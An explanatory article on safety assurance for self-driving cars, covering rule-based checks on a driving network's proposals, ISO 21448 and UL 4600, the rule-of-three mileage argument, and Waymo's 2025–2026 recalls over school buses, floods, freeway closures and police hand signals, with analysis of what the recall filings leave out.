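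The full system also raised the success rate of UniAD from 32.0% to 69.0% and that of BridgeDrive, a stronger driving model, from 85.0% to 90.3%. On a more realistic set of simulated scenes, SparseDriveV2 improved from 48.8% to 63.6%, though the ride became less comfortable. Part of the gain on Fail2Drive may come from better sensing. SparseDriveV2 and UniAD normally use only cameras, but the team trained extra detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles on CARLA data and did not measure how much they contributed.

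### Changing the manoeuvre but not the diagnosis

In one test, a vehicle cut in and blocked the road. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B choosing the manoeuvres, the car crept forward, swerved left and then crept again. Each manoeuvre depended on the same description of the scene, which was wrong about how the other vehicle was moving, which side was open and where the car could drive. The car had a collision and ran out of time after 72.9% of the route.

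Two larger models completed the route without a collision. Anthropic's Opus 5 tried to pass on the right, failed, reversed to make room and tried again. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also misjudged the vehicle's motion at first, but the mistake did no harm because the model braked and waited. When the vehicle stayed where it was, the model corrected its description and chose to pass on the right.

The failed run was atypical for Qwen. Across all routes, the system succeeded 80.5% of the time with Qwen and 83.4% with either of the larger models, compared with 74.0% without recovery manoeuvres. The safety gap was wider, at 0.210 collisions per route with Qwen and 0.125 with GPT-6 Astra.

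All these results benefit from a simulator that pauses while the vision-language model chooses a manoeuvre. In a separate timing test, Opus 5 took a median of 4.7 seconds. A car at 45 mph travels about 94 metres in that time, so on a real road another system would need to keep it safe meanwhile.

### Gaps that the rules share

A rule checker helps most when its rule needs less information than the planner does. To reject a path into the printed wall, the checker only needs the information that something solid is in the way. In a test of this scenario, SparseDriveV2 alone hit the wall, while the full system stopped and drove on once the road was clear. The next table applies this principle to other situations, assuming the rules cover only collisions, permitted areas and distance from people.

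| Situation | Proposal from the network | Information the rules receive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar carton in the aisle | Drive on | A solid object in the path | Rejected |
| A route that ends on the pavement | Take it | A map that marks the pavement | Rejected |
| A clear plastic sheet that no sensor registers | Drive on | An empty aisle | Accepted |
| A burning vehicle beside an open lane | Drive past | A clear lane | Accepted |
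| An overloaded shelf | Lift it | A shelf in the right place, with nobody nearby | Accepted |

The plastic sheet requires a different sensor. The fire and the overloaded shelf require new rules, which someone has to think of, just as with a missing precondition. Existing rules can also have gaps. AutoAgent0 checks paths from SparseDriveV2 by comparing only the end of each path with the map, so a path that crosses the pavement and returns to the road could pass the check.

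The network and the rules may also fail together because they use the same information. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn of this in systems whose parts share data or internal representations. The driver in *Lao Siji* learns where to steer, while rules help control its speed. But those rules rely on a network's estimate of the vehicle ahead, so if the network misses that vehicle, the rules may not slow the car. AutoAgent0 takes its object list from BridgeDrive's detector even when BridgeDrive is also the driver. That pairing gained the least from the checks, though BridgeDrive was already the best driver, so it had the least room to improve.

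Ma and colleagues recommend a safety filter that is separate from the world model and makes its own assumptions. Giving the filter its own sensor also helps. The wheel check that finally stopped the Cruise car did not rely on its cameras, but it could detect a problem only after the car had started to drag the woman.

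## Approving and correcting fleets while unforeseen situations remain

Developers would never release a car if they waited until it had no unmodelled scenarios left. Before release, they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and afterwards they have to correct the problems that appear in traffic. In the United States, no federal agency approves a car's self-driving software before it goes into service. NHTSA acts later, by investigating defects and overseeing recalls. Some states also require permits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend or restrict the permits it issues, as it did after the Cruise crash.

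### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers harm that a car can cause when nothing in it has broken, such as when its camera works but its software classifies a deep flood as a puddle. A different standard covers a camera that stops working. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous.

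| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car stops at a red light, as it did in testing | The car slows down for a deep flood but drives into it, and the developer has found this out |
| Unknown | The car would give way to a horse-drawn hearse, but nobody has tried it | The car would drive into a closed lane if the cones stood in a certain pattern, and nobody has noticed |

The developer has to make both the known and the unknown group of hazardous scenarios small enough. For known hazards, it can change the software, keep the car away from places where they occur, and test the result. It searches for unknown hazards through simulation, test tracks and long drives on public roads. Any hazard it finds joins the known group until somebody fixes it. A software update can also make a previously safe scenario hazardous, and nobody will know until a test or a car on the road encounters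 it.

The standard requires evidence that the risk from unknown hazards is acceptably low, but nobody can list the hazards in that group. Developers can only estimate its size, for instance from how often new types of situation still appear (the Good-Turing approach) or from how far the cars have driven without harm.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers how to assemble such evidence. Koopman, who analysed the Cruise crash, was its main author. The standard requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough, with evidence for each step. It lists many hazards and mistakes that the developer must either address or justify leaving out. It also requires an assessor who is independent of the developer, but it sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles.

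A safety case for a robotaxi might include the claim that the car remains stopped for a school bus with its stop arm out. Under UL 4600, the developer also chooses measurements that would reveal after release that the claim is false, such as the number of buses passed per thousand encounters. If that number is too high, the argument has failed and the developer has to revise it, even if no child has been hurt. These measurements are the standard's best protection against gaps nobody foresaw, because its lists help only with hazards somebody has already thought of, and a team that wants to launch may be too easily convinced by its own argument.

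### Three divided by the miles

A long drive without harm is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that serious events occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability of seeing none in n miles is then e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λn = ln 20, which is very nearly 3, so a developer that has seen no events in n miles can be 95% confident that

λ ≤ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower.

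NHTSA estimates that US roads had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024 and about 1.1 in 2025. Dividing 3 by the lower rate gives about 273 million miles.

| Miles without a death | Upper limit, in deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 16 million | 18.8 |
| 100 million | 3.0 |
| 200 million | 1.5 |
| 273 million | 1.1 |
| 2.73 billion | 0.11 |

Even 200 million miles without a death would not be enough to show, by this method alone, that a fleet matches the average American driver. One death raises the constant from 3 to about 4.7 and the required distance to about 431 million miles. The national average is also a rough benchmark because it includes drunk drivers, motorcycles and country roads where no robotaxi operates.

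Someone also has to decide which deaths to count. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of vehicles waiting at a light, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. A count of all fatal crashes that involve a robotaxi includes this one, though the Waymo could hardly have prevented it.

Developers can compare a fleet's safety with that of human drivers sooner by studying injuries, which are much more common than deaths. If human drivers had a certain type of crash once per million miles, three million miles without one would be enough to show with about 95% confidence that the fleet has a lower rate. But fewer minor crashes do not guarantee fewer deaths, especially if deaths come from rare situations that seldom cause minor crashes.

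### A new version starts a new record

The rule of three assumes a constant rate, but new software can change that rate. According to NHTSA's *Investigation* PE25013, opened in October 2025, Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about two million a week. At that pace, driving 273 million miles would take more than two and a half years, and Waymo releases new software far more often than that.

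Waymo's software release of August 20, 2025 reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the company began replacing it on November 5. The fleet would have driven about 16 million miles with it in those roughly eight weeks. With no deaths over that distance, the upper limit on the death rate is 18.8 per 100 million miles, about 17 times the national rate.

Starting from zero with each version would be too strict, because most of the software stays the same and the developer can rerun old situations in simulation. But a developer who counts the earlier miles needs to argue that the change did not affect whatever made them safe. For example, the August release introduced a fault around school buses that the first 100 million miles could not have revealed.

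### Waymo's recalls

A company that finds a safety defect in vehicles already on the road has to file a recall report with NHTSA. Waymo owns its cars and updates them remotely, so its recalls don't involve letters to owners or visits to a garage, and the fix is sometimes complete before the paperwork begins. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed in May 2025 after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, covers 1,212 vehicles with software from before November 7, 2024.

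Waymo has filed five more since then:

| Filed | Problem | Vehicles | Response | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 10, 2025 | Cars drive on while a school bus is still stopped | 3,067 | Software update, complete on November 17, 2025 | More incidents, and a federal query in November 2026 |
| May 6, 2026 | Cars slow down for floods on faster roads but do not stop | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive | Final remedy still in development at the time of filing |
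| June 17, 2026 | Cars enter construction zones on freeways | 3,871 | Software update and better information about closures | Eleven entries into closed lanes in October and November |
| November 19, 2026 | Cars enter closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Withdrawal from freeways | Final remedy still in development on November 30 |
| November 19, 2026 | Cars do not stay stopped after a police hand signal | 4,488 | Software update, complete on November 6, 2026 | No recurrence reported by November 30 |

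The counts differ partly because the fleet grew and partly because the recalls cover different vehicles. The flood recall covers Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems, while the June recall covers only fifth-generation cars that can drive on freeways without a driver. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites an early report that put the November recalls at 3,871 vehicles. That number is probably a mix-up, since it matches the June figure. Later reports based on NHTSA's notices give 4,488.

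### Stopped for the bus, then driving on

When a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, American drivers generally have to stop and wait until the lights are off and the arm is folded back. NHTSA began its 2025 investigation after a media report about a Waymo in Georgia. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, passed close to students getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm on the other side.

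Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long been designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The August software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path.

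The car had therefore recognised that it should wait for the school bus, but it gave higher priority to not blocking the bus. Each aim makes sense on its own. The harm came from ranking them in this order, after a change to a different part of the system. In response, Waymo changed the system so that clearing the way no longer takes priority over waiting for the bus.

In the first known case, on September 22, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then went past it. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and a safety committee decided on October 30 to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule. Waymo knew of 12 citations, the last on November 14, and no collisions. Its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before deciding on a recall. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company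 believed the update had made its cars better than people in this situation.

Tanya Topka of NHTSA emailed Waymo on November 24 about a complaint from Austin's school district (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The district had documented 19 cases and wanted the cars to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Axios reports that five of the cases occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) places all 19 after the update, which is almost certainly wrong because the rollout had ended only a week before NHTSA's email. Some of the November cases may also have involved cars that had not yet received the new version.

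Waymo declined to keep its cars away at school times, according to Wilson. That restriction would have narrowed the operational design domain and protected children even if the engineers had misunderstood the fault. It would also have reduced service at busy times of day, and school buses stop all over a city, not only near schools.

### Did the school bus fix work?

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal check of whether a remedy was adequate. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* puts its scope at 2,895 vehicles, slightly fewer than the original recall. NHTSA wrote that most of the incidents it had identified came after November 17, 2025, when the fix was supposed to be on every car. The agency has not disclosed the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

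Without the total, outsiders cannot calculate how much the fix helped. Vehicles drove with the known fault for about eight weeks before the fix, and about 50 weeks passed between the fix and the query. If 20 incidents had occurred in the first period and 30 in the second, 60% would have come after the fix, but the weekly number would have fallen from 2.5 to 0.6. That would be a real improvement, but the problem would still be far from solved. The number of encounters with school buses would be more useful than either figure.

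Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations for passing school buses since March 2026. Some incidents could have gone uncited, because a citation requires a police officer or a camera to catch the car.

The later incidents may not share the original cause either. Wilson reports that in at least one case a remote assistant in Michigan misidentified a school bus. Changing the car's priorities would not prevent that mistake, though the failure looks the same from the kerb. NHTSA's query is meant to determine what caused the incidents and whether the fix is adequate. The NTSB opened its own investigation in January, according to School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026).

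### A flood the car had detected

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio, according to Quartz (2026). The road had a 40 mph limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed.

So the car had detected the hazard, and a better flood detector alone might not have helped. Slowing down is sensible in a puddle, but a car in deep water can lose its grip on the road and drift. The software needed a reason to stop, or a better way to judge when to stop.

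Waymo did not have a final remedy ready. On the same day, it used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving when and where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. This is like closing part of a warehouse floor, and it was available within hours. However, it depends on accurate weather data and can miss a flood from another cause, such as a burst water main on a sunny day. NHTSA accepted the restrictions as an interim remedy and told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final one.

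### Construction zones on the freeway

The freeway failures began in Phoenix, where one Waymo on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane and into active roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

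A fleet with shared software is prone to such clusters. If seven human drivers pass the same cones, one may be distracted and drive through, but the other six will probably not, whereas seven copies of the same program may all do so. The power cut in San Francisco caused a similar cluster of requests for help. Statistically, seven entries into one construction zone are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. Likewise, a thousand safe trips past one set of cones prove little about a different arrangement.

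In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that the cars had wrongly prioritised other freeway hazards "and/or" had not recognised the construction zone. The remedy included new software that improved the recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher among freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information on planned closures and made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a zone.

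Waymo began the update on June 16, resumed some freeway driving on June 25, and had the new software on every car by June 29. Freeway driving had still not resumed in the Bay Area on July 30, when Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that the cars would be back on freeways there within days.

### The November ban

Then it happened again. Between October 1 and November 6, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times. The events of the following two weeks show how little time a company may have to find out whether a correction works:

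| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| November 6 | Waymo updates its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes |
| November 9 | Three Waymos enter a coned-off construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame |
| November 10 | A Waymo on Interstate 280 tries to pass police cars that are slowing traffic, and briefly drives onto the shoulder |
| November 11 | The California DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways |
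| November 17 | The DMV announces the ban, and Waymo says it has stopped freeway service elsewhere too |
| November 19 | Waymo files the recall for closed lanes |

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the recall notice, which reports the eight incidents and the November 6 update. The phrase "reduce exposure" suggests that Waymo was trying to route cars away from closures, though it may also have changed how they recognise closures. Three days after the update, three cars still drove into a closure. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) dates the police roadblock to the next day.

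The roadblock differed from the cones. Police create a "traffic break" by driving slowly across all the lanes to empty the road ahead. A car that treats each police vehicle as an ordinary slow driver would look for a way round. It is not known whether that happened here, but this kind of mistake is to be expected when a system detects every vehicle correctly but fails to recognize what they are doing together.

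The DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the department stressed that the cars had entered the construction zone despite earlier restrictions and corrections. Waymo must supply evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road conditions before the department lifts the ban. The company replied that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

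Waymo had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It still carries passengers on ordinary streets. It plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Rivers wrote on November 30 that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

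Taking cars off freeways reliably keeps them out of closed freeway lanes. As in the flood recall, Waymo used a restriction while it lacked a reliable repair. In the June recall, by contrast, cars returned to freeways after a repair that proved inadequate. Outsiders cannot easily judge how inadequate it was, because Waymo has not published how many closures its cars handled correctly in between.

### An officer hidden from view

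The other November recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo at an intersection was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Citing NHTSA's notice, the Chinese news site 界面新闻 reports in *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026) that, because of the defect, a car that has stopped for a hand signal may not stay stopped.

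A person still remembers the order to stop when a bus hides the officer. In a symbolic model, this memory could be a fact such as `(ordered-to-stop car)`, which persists until an officer waves the car on. The persistence rule that caused trouble with the shelf thrown off the robot would help here. A system that relied only on its current camera images would lose the order once the officer was out of sight. This is one possible explanation, but Waymo has not confirmed any.

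The two sources give different dates for the fix. 界面新闻 reports that the recall covers software that predates a September 17 update, while Claims Journal reports that Waymo completed the update on November 6. Both can be right if Waymo released the update on September 17 and it reached the last car on November 6. The school bus software shows similar gaps between release and installation. One release dated August 20 reached most cars in mid-September.

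### Fewer crashes and a repeated failure

Waymo's crash record is good. In September 2026, the company said its rate of serious crashes was 95% lower than that of human drivers, according to Rivers. An earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, Kusano and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million driverless miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

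Liability claims are a useful check on crash counts because they depend more on who was at fault. In a study the insurer Swiss Re wrote with Waymo, Waymo's cars led to nine claims for property damage and two for injuries over 25.3 million miles. Human drivers would have been expected to produce 78 and 26 over the same distance. Journalists at Understanding AI, who have no stake in Waymo, read the descriptions of its worst crashes and blamed most of them on other drivers.

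None of this evidence is fully independent of Waymo. Outsiders can count crashes because companies must report them to NHTSA, but they rely largely on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions. The figures for human drivers are also uncertain, because many minor crashes go unreported. Still, the differences are large and in the same direction across several methods, so a real reduction in injuries on city streets is by far the most likely explanation.

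Kusano and colleagues compared driving on surface streets, and Waymo opened its freeway service to the public only in November 2025. When judging the freeway ban, a good record at city intersections is therefore weak evidence of how the vehicles handle cones at 65 mph.

The crash record and the recalls can also conflict for a simpler reason. None of the 11 entries into closed lanes caused a crash, so none appears in the crash statistics. By contrast, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026. According to NHTSA's *Investigation* PE26001, the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. That crash counts against Waymo in every comparison, even if investigators find that no driver could have avoided it.

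A rough calculation shows how much danger a good average could hide. At its autumn 2025 pace of two million miles a week, the fleet would drive about 11 million miles in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9, which makes about one closed-lane entry per million miles. If one entry in 100 killed a road worker, these entries alone would cause about one death per 100 million miles, almost the rate for American drivers in all situations combined. The fleet has grown since 2025 and probably drove further, which would lower this estimate, perhaps by half or more.

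The figure of one in 100 is invented, but the record does not rule it out. It is welcome that nobody was hurt in 11 entries, but this is very little evidence about the risk of the twelfth. By the rule of three, 11 entries without a collision give an upper limit of about 3/11, or 27%, for the chance of a collision per entry. The rule is an approximation that works best for large numbers, and the exact limit here is 24%.

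The average also does not show who bears the risk. Passengers, pedestrians and other drivers all benefit from a car that crashes less, but a car in a closed lane endangers almost only the people working there, who did not choose to share their workplace with it. A regulator can therefore accept that Waymo's cars prevent injuries overall and still bar them from freeways. The ban gives up little of the proven benefit, because most of the evidence for that benefit comes from the streets where the cars still drive.

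### What the filings leave out

The recall report form has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it blank in its reports on school buses, floods and construction zones. The school bus report gives a cause elsewhere, in the passage about priority vehicles. The other two describe what the cars did but barely explain why.

For the construction zones, at least four explanations would fit the cars' behaviour, and each calls for a different repair:

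| Possible cause | Repair |
|---|---|
| The perception software missed the cones | Train the detector on more construction zones |
| It detected the cones but misjudged which lane they closed | Improve how the software interprets rows of cones |
| It knew the lane was closed but rated another hazard as worse | Change the order of priority |
| The map or closure list was out of date | Get better data on roadworks |

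Waymo's phrase about prioritizing other hazards "and/or" failing to recognize the zone covers at least the first three, but it does not show which applied to which car. The reports also do not establish whether the priorities were rules an engineer had written or preferences a neural network had learned. Even in the school bus case, where the change was to a method of predicting other road users, Waymo did not specify how the software weighed that prediction against the duty to wait. None of these recalls is therefore a proven case of a gap in a symbolic model.

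Driving between cones into a closed lane, or past a school bus's stop arm, also breaks traffic laws. A separate layer of Waymo's software is meant to check for such violations. The company did not explain in the three reports whether this layer missed the violation, received the wrong information, or had no rule for the situation.

Wilson reports that Waymo wants regulators to adapt the recall process to constantly changing software. The company has a point, since a report filed weeks after a fix does little to protect anyone on the road. But outsiders have few other ways to learn what went wrong, and a faster process that required even less information about causes would make repeated failures harder to understand. For a repair like the one in June, the most useful additions to the report would be how many closures the cars met before and after the repair, and how many they entered.
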